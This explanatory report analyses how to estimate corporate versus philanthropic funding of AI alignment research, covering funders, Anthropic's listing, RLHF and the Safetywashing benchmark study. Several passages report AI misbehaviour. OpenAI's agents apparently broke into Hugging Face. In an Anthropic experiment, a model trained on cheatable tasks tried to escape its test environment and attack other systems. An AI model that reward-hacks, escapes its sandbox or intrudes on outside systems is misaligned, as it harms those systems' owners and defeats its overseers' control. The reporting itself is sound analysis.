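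An estimator can work out the fraction by counting research staff, as with the larger AI companies. If three of 29 employees did alignment research at $400,000 a year each, the company would contribute $1.2 million a year. The estimator needs to repeat the count often because headcount can change quickly. One of Teleskope's investors told Schwartz that the company had added about nine employees between the offer of investment and the payment.

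Research spending by companies that sell evaluations or red-teaming also needs to be divided by source, because their customers may pay for research directly. Suppose such a company spends $12 million on research in a year, with $5 million from investors, $3 million from contracts with AI developers and $4 million from contracts with a government institute. The $8 million from investors and developers counts as corporate funding and the other $4 million as government funding, even though a private company did all the work. If an estimate of the developers' own safety budgets includes outside contracts, the $3 million would need to be subtracted from it to avoid double counting.

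Acquisitions can distort the figures even more. If a security company buys a red-teaming startup for $200 million, the money goes to the startup's shareholders. Research spending stays the same unless the new owner changes the startup's budget, so the purchase price should not be counted as research funding. The startup's later research spending still counts, but the buyer's accounts may not show it separately.

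### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence could outweigh every other startup in this section. Ilya Sutskever, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it in June 2024. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites figures from The Economist that put its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. That total is nearly 40 times what Goodfire has raised and about a third of the $23 billion that The Economist counted for 29 new AI research companies.

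The company's stated aim, like Anthropic's legal purpose, is not enough to make its whole budget safety research. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system much more capable than people that still behaves as intended. But it also says that it intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Building a superintelligence would require a great deal of ordinary AI research and computing, whatever its developers' motives.

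Leaving Safe Superintelligence out would mean treating it as doing no safety research, which is hard to believe. The table shows how much the choice matters in a hypothetical year when other companies spend $300 million on alignment research, philanthropists $400 million and governments $100 million. In every row except the last, Safe Superintelligence is assumed to spend its $8 billion evenly over five years, or $1.6 billion a year.

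| Treatment of Safe Superintelligence | Corporate spending | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | $300 million | 38% |
| A tenth of its spending counted | $460 million | 48% |
| All of its spending counted | $1.9 billion | 79% |
| All $8 billion booked in one year | $8.3 billion | 94% |

It is best to report Safe Superintelligence separately. The main figure for the corporate share would be 38%, with a note that the company could add up to $1.6 billion a year and raise the share to as much as 79%. Readers can then adjust the figure according to how much of the company's work they consider safety research, and still see the trend among other funders. If the estimator included the company in full, the corporate share would jump when it started spending, even if every other funder's spending stayed the same.

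The problem is smaller for a single research area. The company's stated aim does not mention interpretability, control or evaluations, so there is no basis for assigning its billions to any of them. The money belongs on a separate line in a total for the whole field until the company's papers or staff show which areas it works on.

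## Money that is both philanthropic and corporate

Leap Labs' grants and its investment came from different funders, so a researcher could separate them by checking each funder's records. Other payments are harder to classify because they count as philanthropic under one reasonable test and corporate under another.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, have supported AI companies through both philanthropy and investment. They gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 through their foundation, according to Forbes India, and own no stake in OpenAI. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and received shares. Early in 2025 the couple moved those shares into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. If the vehicle sells shares to fund interpretability research, a non-profit will be paying with money that exists because an AI company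 became valuable.

### Three rules for classifying a payment

The simplest rule classifies money by the payer's legal form. Money from a foundation, charity or private individual is philanthropic, and money from a company or an industry association is corporate. This is easy to check because grant records usually name the payer, but an estimator also has to look at who controls the money. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company (LLC) with several affiliated non-profits, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is also an LLC. Only Anthropic's fund should count as corporate, because Anthropic owns it outright, whereas Coefficient mostly directs donors' money.

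Another rule counts money as corporate if the donor earned it from an AI company's profits or shares, whoever now holds it. This requires deciding what an AI company is. Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops large AI models. If Facebook counts, most philanthropic funding of AI safety becomes corporate.

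An estimator can also classify money by who chooses the research, counting it as corporate if a company decides which projects to fund. This rule is the hardest to apply because funders seldom publish how they decide.

| Payment | Payer's legal form | Origin of the wealth | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Philanthropic | Philanthropic, unless Facebook counts as an AI company | Philanthropic: OpenAI, then a non-profit |
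| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | Corporate, except for Eric Schmidt's part | Corporate | Corporate: OpenAI |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Corporate, except for any outside donors' part | Corporate, with the same exception | Mostly corporate: an industry body sets the topics |
| OpenAI Foundation's 2026 commitments | Philanthropic | Corporate | Unclear: the foundation also controls OpenAI |
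| Donations by AI company staff | Philanthropic, except for the employer's match | Corporate | Philanthropic: the donors, or charities they pick |
| Giving from Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Philanthropic | Corporate | Philanthropic: the couple and their advisers |

The Superalignment Fast Grants were not purely corporate. OpenAI launched the $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Grants of $100,000 to $2 million were open to academic labs, non-profits and individuals. Fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded, so whoever chose the recipients had a lot of influence over the research. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists some of the topics OpenAI wanted to fund, including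 interpretability and ways for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case in the table. It is a non-profit, but it controls OpenAI and holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Its $1 billion drive for 2026 covers health as well as AI safety, so only part of the money could go to alignment research. Suppose an area receives $50 million from the Foundation, $50 million from companies and $50 million from other philanthropists. The corporate share is 33% if funders are classified by legal form, and 67% if the Foundation's money is counted as corporate because its wealth comes from OpenAI.

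The best rule for the main figure is to classify money by the payer's legal form, provided that the estimator also checks who controls the payer. The corporate share is meant to measure what companies and their investors pay, and someone who donates their own stock is no longer acting as an investor. Gifts from AI wealth can appear on a separate line within philanthropic spending, so that readers can count them as corporate if they prefer.

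### Reworking the 2024 total

McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 includes $12.9 million from the two company-linked programmes and $10 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. None of these amounts is certain to have come from a single kind of funder.

NSF describes its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. McAleese expected the programme to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, so the $5 million from Open Philanthropy was a quarter of the expected total. Applying that share to 2024 gives $2.5 million.

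The table gives the total under four treatments. Schmidt's contribution to the Fast Grants is assumed to be $5 million, for illustration.

| Treatment | Companies | Philanthropists | Government | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each programme assigned to whoever runs it | $12.9 million | $88.3 million | $10.0 million | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy credited with its part of the NSF programme | $12.9 million | $90.8 million | $7.5 million | 12% |
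| Schmidt also credited with $5 million | $7.9 million | $95.8 million | $7.5 million | 7% |
| Open Philanthropy's money counted as corporate because of Facebook | $79.0 million | $24.7 million | $7.5 million | 71% |

The last row shows why the origin-of-wealth rule needs a narrow definition of an AI company. Without one, counting Facebook as an AI company raises the corporate share from 12% to 71%, though the funding itself is unchanged. Schmidt's contribution matters much less, since crediting him with $5 million lowers the corporate share only from 31% to 28% when the $32 million estimate for companies' own safety teams is included.

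In *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies*, Cooper (2024) reports that NSF chose 11 projects in June 2024, with $10.9 million in total funding. If all of Open Philanthropy's $5 million went to those projects, the government paid only $5.9 million. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under its AI focus area, so McAleese's figures for the funder probably include the $5 million in the year it made the award. If that year was 2024, his total counts the money twice, and the estimator should remove the grant to NSF before crediting Open Philanthropy with part of the NSF programme.

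### What the stock market listings change

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). A listing makes gifts easier because donors and charities can sell shares on a public market. OpenAI's listing is less certain. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its prospectus by the time Anthropic set its share price (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), but later coverage of Anthropic's filing still described OpenAI's filing as confidential.

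The sums attached to these listings differ greatly in how firm they are.

| Source of giving | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price | Shares already transferred, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable pledges with no fixed dates or recipients |
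| Anthropic's staff and the company's match | $541 million in matching expenses in 2025 | Running programme; most staff shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | About $500 million in November 2025 | Already in a non-profit vehicle |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in 2025 | Foundation owns the shares; it gave away $7.6 million in 2024 |
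| New giving from AI wealth in general | $40 billion a year | Projection that depends on both listings |

Anthropic announced its fund, subject to stockholder approval, on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic reported in its prospectus eight days later that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, and it did not mention a vote. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price settles 50% above the last milestone. With a starting price of $83, the first milestone would be $124.50.

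The fund may never pay for alignment research. Anthropic mentions large donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. It says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work also has "for-profit value". The board decides where the money goes until it approves a governance structure for the fund, so the fund is corporate under all three rules, whatever it ends up supporting.

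The co-founders' pledge is larger but less binding. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, they held about 1.70 billion shares between them at the end of September. At the offer price, 80% of those shares would be worth $113 billion, close to the reported $112 billion. But Faisal reports that the company called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its original filing.

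Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including the staff programme, but gives no breakdown. The fund accounts for 5% and the co-founders' pledges for about 8%, which leaves about 7% for staff pledges and the company's match. At the offer price that is roughly $100 billion, though the calculation is crude because the company's share count changes. About half of Anthropic's employees take part. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

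Stan stresses that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, presents his estimate of $40 billion a year as the output of a model, not a commitment. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the likely increase in intended giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. It also quotes Ben Morton Wright, founder of a philanthropy consultancy, who is "not seeing hard evidence" so far that billions are being committed to major problems.

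All these figures cover giving to every cause. Open Philanthropy had spent about 12% of its giving on AI safety by the time of McAleese's overview. If new donors gave the same share of $40 billion a year, AI safety would receive $4.8 billion, about eleven times the rough total of $440 million for 2025. If they gave 1%, the resulting $400 million would still nearly double that total. The lower figure may be closer, since Open Philanthropy was unusually interested in AI. But Spear's reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged a tenth of their wealth through Giving What We Can, a group whose main concerns include risks from AI.

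### From a pledge to a payment

Shares can pass through several owners before a researcher spends any of the proceeds. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors give now and recommend grants later. The donor's gift is complete once it enters the account, but at that point no research has received any of the money.

Suppose a co-founder puts $1 billion of shares into a donor-advised fund in 2027. The fund gives $100 million to a grant-maker in 2028, and the grant-maker awards $60 million of this to an alignment group for three years of work starting in January 2029. If the group spends the award evenly, philanthropic spending on alignment rises by $20 million in 2029, whereas adding up the three announcements would give $1.16 billion.

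The same caution applies to Anthropic's donation match, which an estimator should leave out until a recipient reports spending the money on alignment. The $541 million expense for 2025 exceeds the $440 million estimated for all AI safety philanthropy that year, but it is an accounting cost for matching gifts to any cause. Even small programmes pay out slowly. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, and McAleese counted only $3 million of it in 2024.

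The number of grant-makers may also limit how fast pledges become payments. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion a year, 60 people would have to direct an average of about $17 million each.

Some of the payments may be hard to find. Unlike a US private foundation, Anthropic's LLC does not have to publish tax returns or give away a set fraction of its assets every year. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that decisions therefore stay with the company and "transparency is voluntary". Sultan and Shah write in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic plans to publish a public-benefit report. An estimator could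 use the report if it lists recipients and amounts.

### Whether AI wealth should count as philanthropy

The case for counting these gifts as philanthropy is that the donor gets no product in return. If an Anthropic employee gives shares to a university group, the group doesn't owe Anthropic a tool or service. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by keeping work with for-profit value inside the company and setting up a separate fund for giving. Tuna made a related argument when she told Forbes India that the couple moved their Anthropic stake so that the returns would go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

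This argument is weaker for company grant programmes. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the results of the supervision research its Fast Grants paid for, because it trains models that are becoming harder for people to supervise. The grants are less valuable to OpenAI than research it keeps private, since its competitors could use the published results too.

Stan objects that AI wealth ties independent research to the value of the companies that researchers are meant to scrutinise. Her example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If AI valuations fell sharply, groups like Redwood could lose funding just as companies were cutting their own safety research.

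For now, this dependence is small for Coefficient's main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. They had about $21 billion in late 2025, counting his fortune and their foundation, so a $500 million stake in Anthropic was about 2% of their wealth. The stake has probably grown since, but it would have to grow many times over to dominate their giving. Stan's argument is stronger for the new donors. Before the listing, Spear's valued the co-founders' pledges at $86.8 billion. At the offer price, the pledges were worth $112 billion, although none of the co-founders had promised a larger fraction of their shares.

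A corporate share based on funders' legal form would not show this risk. Suppose companies spend $300 million a year on alignment, donors with AI wealth $300 million, other philanthropists $400 million and governments $100 million. The corporate share is 27%, but 55% of the money depends on AI valuations. If a crash halves spending by the companies and the AI donors, the field loses $300 million a year, half of it from money recorded as philanthropic. Alignment researchers already saw a major donor's wealth disappear when FTX collapsed.

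Critics also worry about independence. Wolfolds warned that non-profits tend to change their programmes to suit "where the money is". Personal ties could add to the pressure, since Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a particular finding. To keep its AI policy work credibly independent, Coefficient now donates any shares it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

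That policy covers Coefficient's own investments but not the shares its outside donors may hold. A donor who has sold all their Anthropic stock has less reason to mind a damaging safety test than one who still owns $50 million of it, even if both give the same amount to the same evaluator. Researchers concerned with independence should therefore record whether the donor still held shares when the grant was made. Securities filings show this for Anthropic's co-founders, but most employees' holdings are private.

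## Separating safety research from product work

Even when an estimator knows who paid for a project, it may be unclear whether the project was safety research. The corporate share depends most on whether training on human feedback is counted, because so many people at AI companies do it.

### How a safety technique became product work

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, and the developer usually has to write a formula for that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. The paper notes that a formula is hard to write for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and that a robot may score well on a crude one without doing what anyone wanted.

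They showed people pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and the system then trained to earn a high score from it. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

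With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The paper gives both a safety reason and a practical reason for the research. It cites concerns that the objectives of AI systems may conflict with human values, and it aims to make reinforcement learning work on more tasks without requiring much human time.

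Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When answers were supposed to rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but they were no less biased.

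InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. In a footnote, the researchers distinguished their aim of aligning general-purpose models from the common practice of tuning a model for a company's own use. But they concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment training was a better investment than a larger model. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

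ChatGPT brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the public in November 2022. ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3, so one reader overstated the case when commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Christiano, that RLHF was roughly the only difference between the two. Still, few people would now dispute that RLHF has great commercial value.

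RLHF is now a routine part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* groups it with related methods, such as training on feedback from another AI model, and lists "post-training teams at most labs" as the people doing this work. The review marks the entry "non-agenda", presumably because companies do this work routinely.

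### Whether the area was ever philanthropic

The 2017 paper had six authors. Three worked at DeepMind, which Google owned, two worked at OpenAI, and the sixth, Tom Brown, gave a personal email address and no employer. Fractional counting makes the paper 50% corporate, or 60% if Brown is left out. OpenAI was still a non-profit and received its $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy that year, so philanthropists may have paid for part of OpenAI's contribution. Even if they paid for all of it and for Brown's work, their share would be half.

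An earlier starting date would give a different answer. Christiano and colleagues cite research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as a 2012 study of much simpler systems. Anyone who dates the area from that earlier work would need to check the acknowledgements for who funded those researchers.

By 2022 OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, so InstructGPT counts as corporate research. Paul Christiano worked on it but had left for the non-profit Alignment Research Center by the time the paper appeared, so counting by current affiliation could misclassify his contribution as non-profit.

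Human feedback is a poor example of an area that moved from philanthropic to corporate funding, because a company paid for much of the founding paper. Since then, the work has changed mainly in scale and commercial value.

Delaney and colleagues put RLHF in the same category as some research that is much further from the market. This includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted model and a stronger model learns to imitate the team. They expect companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF, which pay off sooner. If so, the category could look well funded even if debate had little corporate money, so an estimator should measure RLHF and debate separately.

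### How far the definition moves the result

The 2024 shallow review estimated that more than 1,000 FTEs worked on RLHF and similar methods. The 2025 review put it at more than 500 "in some sense". Both figures are rough minimums, so the lower number is weak evidence that companies cut back.

The table illustrates how much the corporate share depends on whether these people are counted. It uses McAleese's $88.3 million of philanthropic grants for 2024 and his $32 million estimate for company safety teams, and excludes government money and company grant programmes. The figures of 1,000 people working on post-training and a full cost of $1 million each are assumptions.

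| Company work counted as alignment | Company spending | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams only | $32 million | 27% |
| Safety teams and 5% of post-training | $82 million | 48% |
| Safety teams and 10% of post-training | $132 million | 60% |
| Safety teams and 25% of post-training | $282 million | 76% |
| All post-training, without adding safety teams | $1 billion | 92% |

The corporate share passes 50% once about 6% of post-training work counts as alignment research. A better headcount would help much less than a better definition of alignment research, because even if only 500 people worked on post-training, counting all of them as alignment researchers would still give a corporate share of 85%.

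The 92% is also biased upwards, because the illustration applies the broad definition only to companies. Universities study human feedback too, often with government money. An estimator who uses the broad definition for companies should also search for other funders' work that meets it.

### Four allocation rules

Counting all post-training as safety research is too broad, but excluding all of it may miss real safety research. Researchers can separate the safety work from the product work in several ways.

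| Rule | What it counts | Data required | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Projects that the company or its researchers describe as safety work | Papers, announcements and project descriptions | Add a safety rationale to product work |
| Team membership | Everything done by safety teams | Names, teams and dates | Rename a product team |
| Fixed percentage | The same fraction of all dual-purpose spending | The total cost of that work | Move unrelated costs into the total |
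| Extra spending | Spending beyond what the product alone would justify | The actual budget and an estimate of a profit-only budget | Claim that it would otherwise have spent very little |

Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on post-training and would spend $170 million for product reasons alone. Projects with a stated safety purpose cost $60 million, and the company's alignment team costs $20 million. If philanthropists are the only other funders of the area and spend $40 million, the results are as follows.

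| Rule | Company spending counted | Corporate share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | $60 million | 60% |
| Team membership | $20 million | 33% |
| Fixed percentage, set at 25% | $50 million | 56% |
| Extra spending | $30 million | 43% |

Classifying work by its **stated purpose** is the easiest rule to apply from outside, but also the easiest to game. InstructGPT would count entirely as safety research, despite its value to customers, because its researchers described it as alignment research. Even Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that progress on RLHF should not automatically count as progress on alignment.

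Companies also describe safety broadly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as priorities, and Anthropic expects many of the roadmap's goals to need people from across the company. But *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), an Anthropic post about preventing misuse, appeared under the heading "Product". An estimator who sorted posts by heading would leave out work that the roadmap lists as a safety priority.

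Grant applicants have similar incentives. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers may describe work on general capabilities as safety research to appeal to funders. If estimators accept applicants' descriptions, they will overestimate philanthropic spending on alignment as well.

**Team membership** is easier to verify, because outsiders can often link named people to teams and papers, but it can classify very similar work differently. InstructGPT counts as safety research because the Alignment team made it. ChatGPT used much the same method, but a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credits it to a team led by John Schulman, whose focus was reinforcement learning. If that team was not a safety team, ChatGPT does not count as safety research under this rule.

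The rule can also overcount safety research. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", where people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. They might classify the same paper as ordinary capabilities research if someone else had written it. Reading a sample of each team's papers would help catch these cases, as well as product teams that have only changed their names.

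**A fixed percentage** avoids having to judge each project, but there is seldom a good reason to choose one percentage over another. The training run for the largest InstructGPT produced a model that was both more helpful and more truthful, so its compute doesn't divide naturally between safety and product work. The estimate also depends on what the total includes. A quarter of that run is 15 petaflop/s-days, but a quarter of that run and GPT-3's original training combined is 925.

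This rule also counts product growth as growth in safety spending. If the company in the example doubled its post-training budget to support new products, its counted safety spending would rise from $50 million to $100 million even if no one did more safety work. The percentage is therefore more useful for showing a range, as in the earlier table, than for measuring change.

**Extra spending** comes closest to measuring what a company pays for safety's sake. For a company's work on area *a* in year *t*, the formula is

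E(a, t) = A(a, t) − M(a, t)

where A is actual spending and M is what a company interested only in profit would spend. In 2017 no major product depended on learning from human preferences, so most of the cost of the research would probably count as extra. By 2022 InstructGPT had shown that this training could please customers more than a model 100 times larger, so a profit-seeking company would have paid for it anyway. The comment about Schulman's team supports this, since its writer thought the team would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

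M is hard to estimate. Internal budget requests might show which projects managers approved for commercial reasons, but outsiders rarely see them. A rival that makes few safety claims could serve as a comparison, but its budget is usually secret too, and it may sell a different product. Reputation and regulation also belong in M, because safety work that prevents a scandal or a fine protects profits.

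A company may also give up some performance for safety, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on feedback made their model worse at some standard language tests, and removed most of the loss by mixing in more of the model's original training data. The computing for that extra training counts as spending, but any sales a company loses because its model performs worse do not.

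Team membership is the best basis for the main figure because outsiders can check it and the result does not rise automatically with product budgets. Other post-training should appear on a separate line, with a range. Extra spending is a useful supplement when a company releases enough data, but a low figure may mean that companies are already paying for the work because it is profitable, in which case grant-makers' money is less likely to be needed.

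### What commercial incentives suggest

The incentives analysis by Delaney and colleagues gives outsiders a rough guide to which areas a profit-seeking company would fund. Delaney and colleagues consider reputation, regulation and usefulness for 11 kinds of research, then predict how companies' efforts will change over the next few years. The table summarises their main points from 2024.

| Area | Commercial reasons to do it | Commercial limits | Predicted effort |
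|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | More helpful models and fewer offensive answers | Debate and similar methods need years of research | No large fall |
| Interpretability | Helps with hiring, explainability rules and model design | Customers barely notice it, and it could encourage regulation | No large fall |
| Robustness | Allows use in high-stakes settings such as surgery | Can reduce peak performance | No large fall |
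| Safety evaluations | Satisfy regulators and support safety claims | A failed test may harm the company's reputation | No large fall |
| Honest AI | Fewer false answers | Some methods are still very theoretical | Some growth |
| Unlearning | Helps with privacy law and misuse | Does little to make models more useful | Some growth |
| Power-seeking | Could reduce liability for serious accidents | May restrict what AI agents can do | Some growth |
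| Control | Might allow companies to use models they do not fully trust | Little publicity value | Some growth |
| Multi-agent safety | Customers need agents that work well together | Blame for failures is hard to assign | Little growth |
| Safety by design | Governments might eventually require it | Unlikely to improve current models | Little growth |
| Model organisms | Few | May cause alarm, regulation or legal liability | Little growth |

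Under the extra-spending rule, this suggests that M is high for RLHF and low for model organisms of misalignment. Spending $5 million on model organisms is therefore better evidence that a company will pay for safety than spending the same on RLHF.

The analysis relies on judgement and gives no dollar amounts. It also leaves out the values of companies' leaders and staff, because it is unclear how these would affect research priorities. This is a serious omission for Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the weak incentives. Regulation has also changed since 2024. The analysis cites President Biden's order that companies share safety test results with the US government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

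### Testing whether safety benchmarks measure capability

A company may cite its models' higher scores on a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, as evidence that its work improved safety. Ren and colleagues examined whether such scores measure anything distinct from general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They adjusted each test to have the same average and spread, and put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of tests along which the models varied most. The capability score of model *i* is

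Capability score(i) = (B · PC₁)(i)

This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

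| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning public votes against another model | 62.1% |
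| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to human feedback because both measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model, so a higher score is weak evidence that it spent its post-training budget on safety.

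The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

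One objection is that a correlation across different models does not show what a technique does to one model. People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, so feedback training can raise preference scores without a larger model. Ren and colleagues similarly accept that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model, but they reply that researchers often ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular.

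The sample is also small. If all 26 models had Chatbot Arena scores and were independent, the 95% range around the 62.1% correlation with Chatbot Arena would run from about 31% to 81%, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. Some models come from the same families, so the estimate is even less certain. The MT-Bench result is more certain, with a range of about 58% to 90%.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not prove a benchmark is good, because it can still fail to measure safety. They did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

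A later experiment avoided some of these problems by comparing the same model before and after training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The model misbehaved less before this training, as did several public Claude models. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a change in safety than a ranking of different models, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself and another language model simulated the results of the model's actions.

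For spending estimates, the Safetywashing test is most useful for checking a project's stated purpose. If a company's only evidence of safety progress is a higher MT-Bench score, the estimator should put the project on the post-training line. A correlation can't be converted into a share of a budget, so the 78.7% correlation for MT-Bench does not mean that 78.7% of the money went to capabilities.

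### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences against attackers and against misbehaviour by its own AI agents. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began before the July incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI that drew public attention to AI agents breaking into outside systems.

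The engineers should probably not count toward the corporate share of alignment research. The results Anthropic lists include giving fewer accounts access to its models, blocking outgoing network traffic by default and retiring old systems. This work mostly applies known security methods, so it isn't research.

The four rules matter more to someone measuring safety spending in general. If the reassignment lasted three months, it amounted to about 38 FTEs, or $38 million at $1 million each. An estimator going by stated purpose would count nearly all of this as safety, because Anthropic's roadmap lists security as a priority, although reliability and privacy are also ordinary product concerns. An estimator going by team membership would count nothing if the engineers stayed on their product teams' staff lists, but all $38 million if the estimator classified them by their temporary jobs. A fixed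 share of 25% would give about $9 million.

The extra spending is harder to estimate. Any company with valuable models and customer data has a commercial reason to protect them, and Anthropic said that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. But it also interrupted most new product development, which suggests that it gave security more weight than usual, though the reason may only be that the commercial risk was unusually high. Without Anthropic's internal plans, the estimate ranges from nothing to the full $38 million.

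A headcount also depends on when it is taken. If Glass.ai had counted the 150 engineers as safety staff that spring, its figure for Anthropic would have risen from 119 to 269, then fallen when the engineers returned to their products. Counting the months each person spent on safety work avoids this jump.

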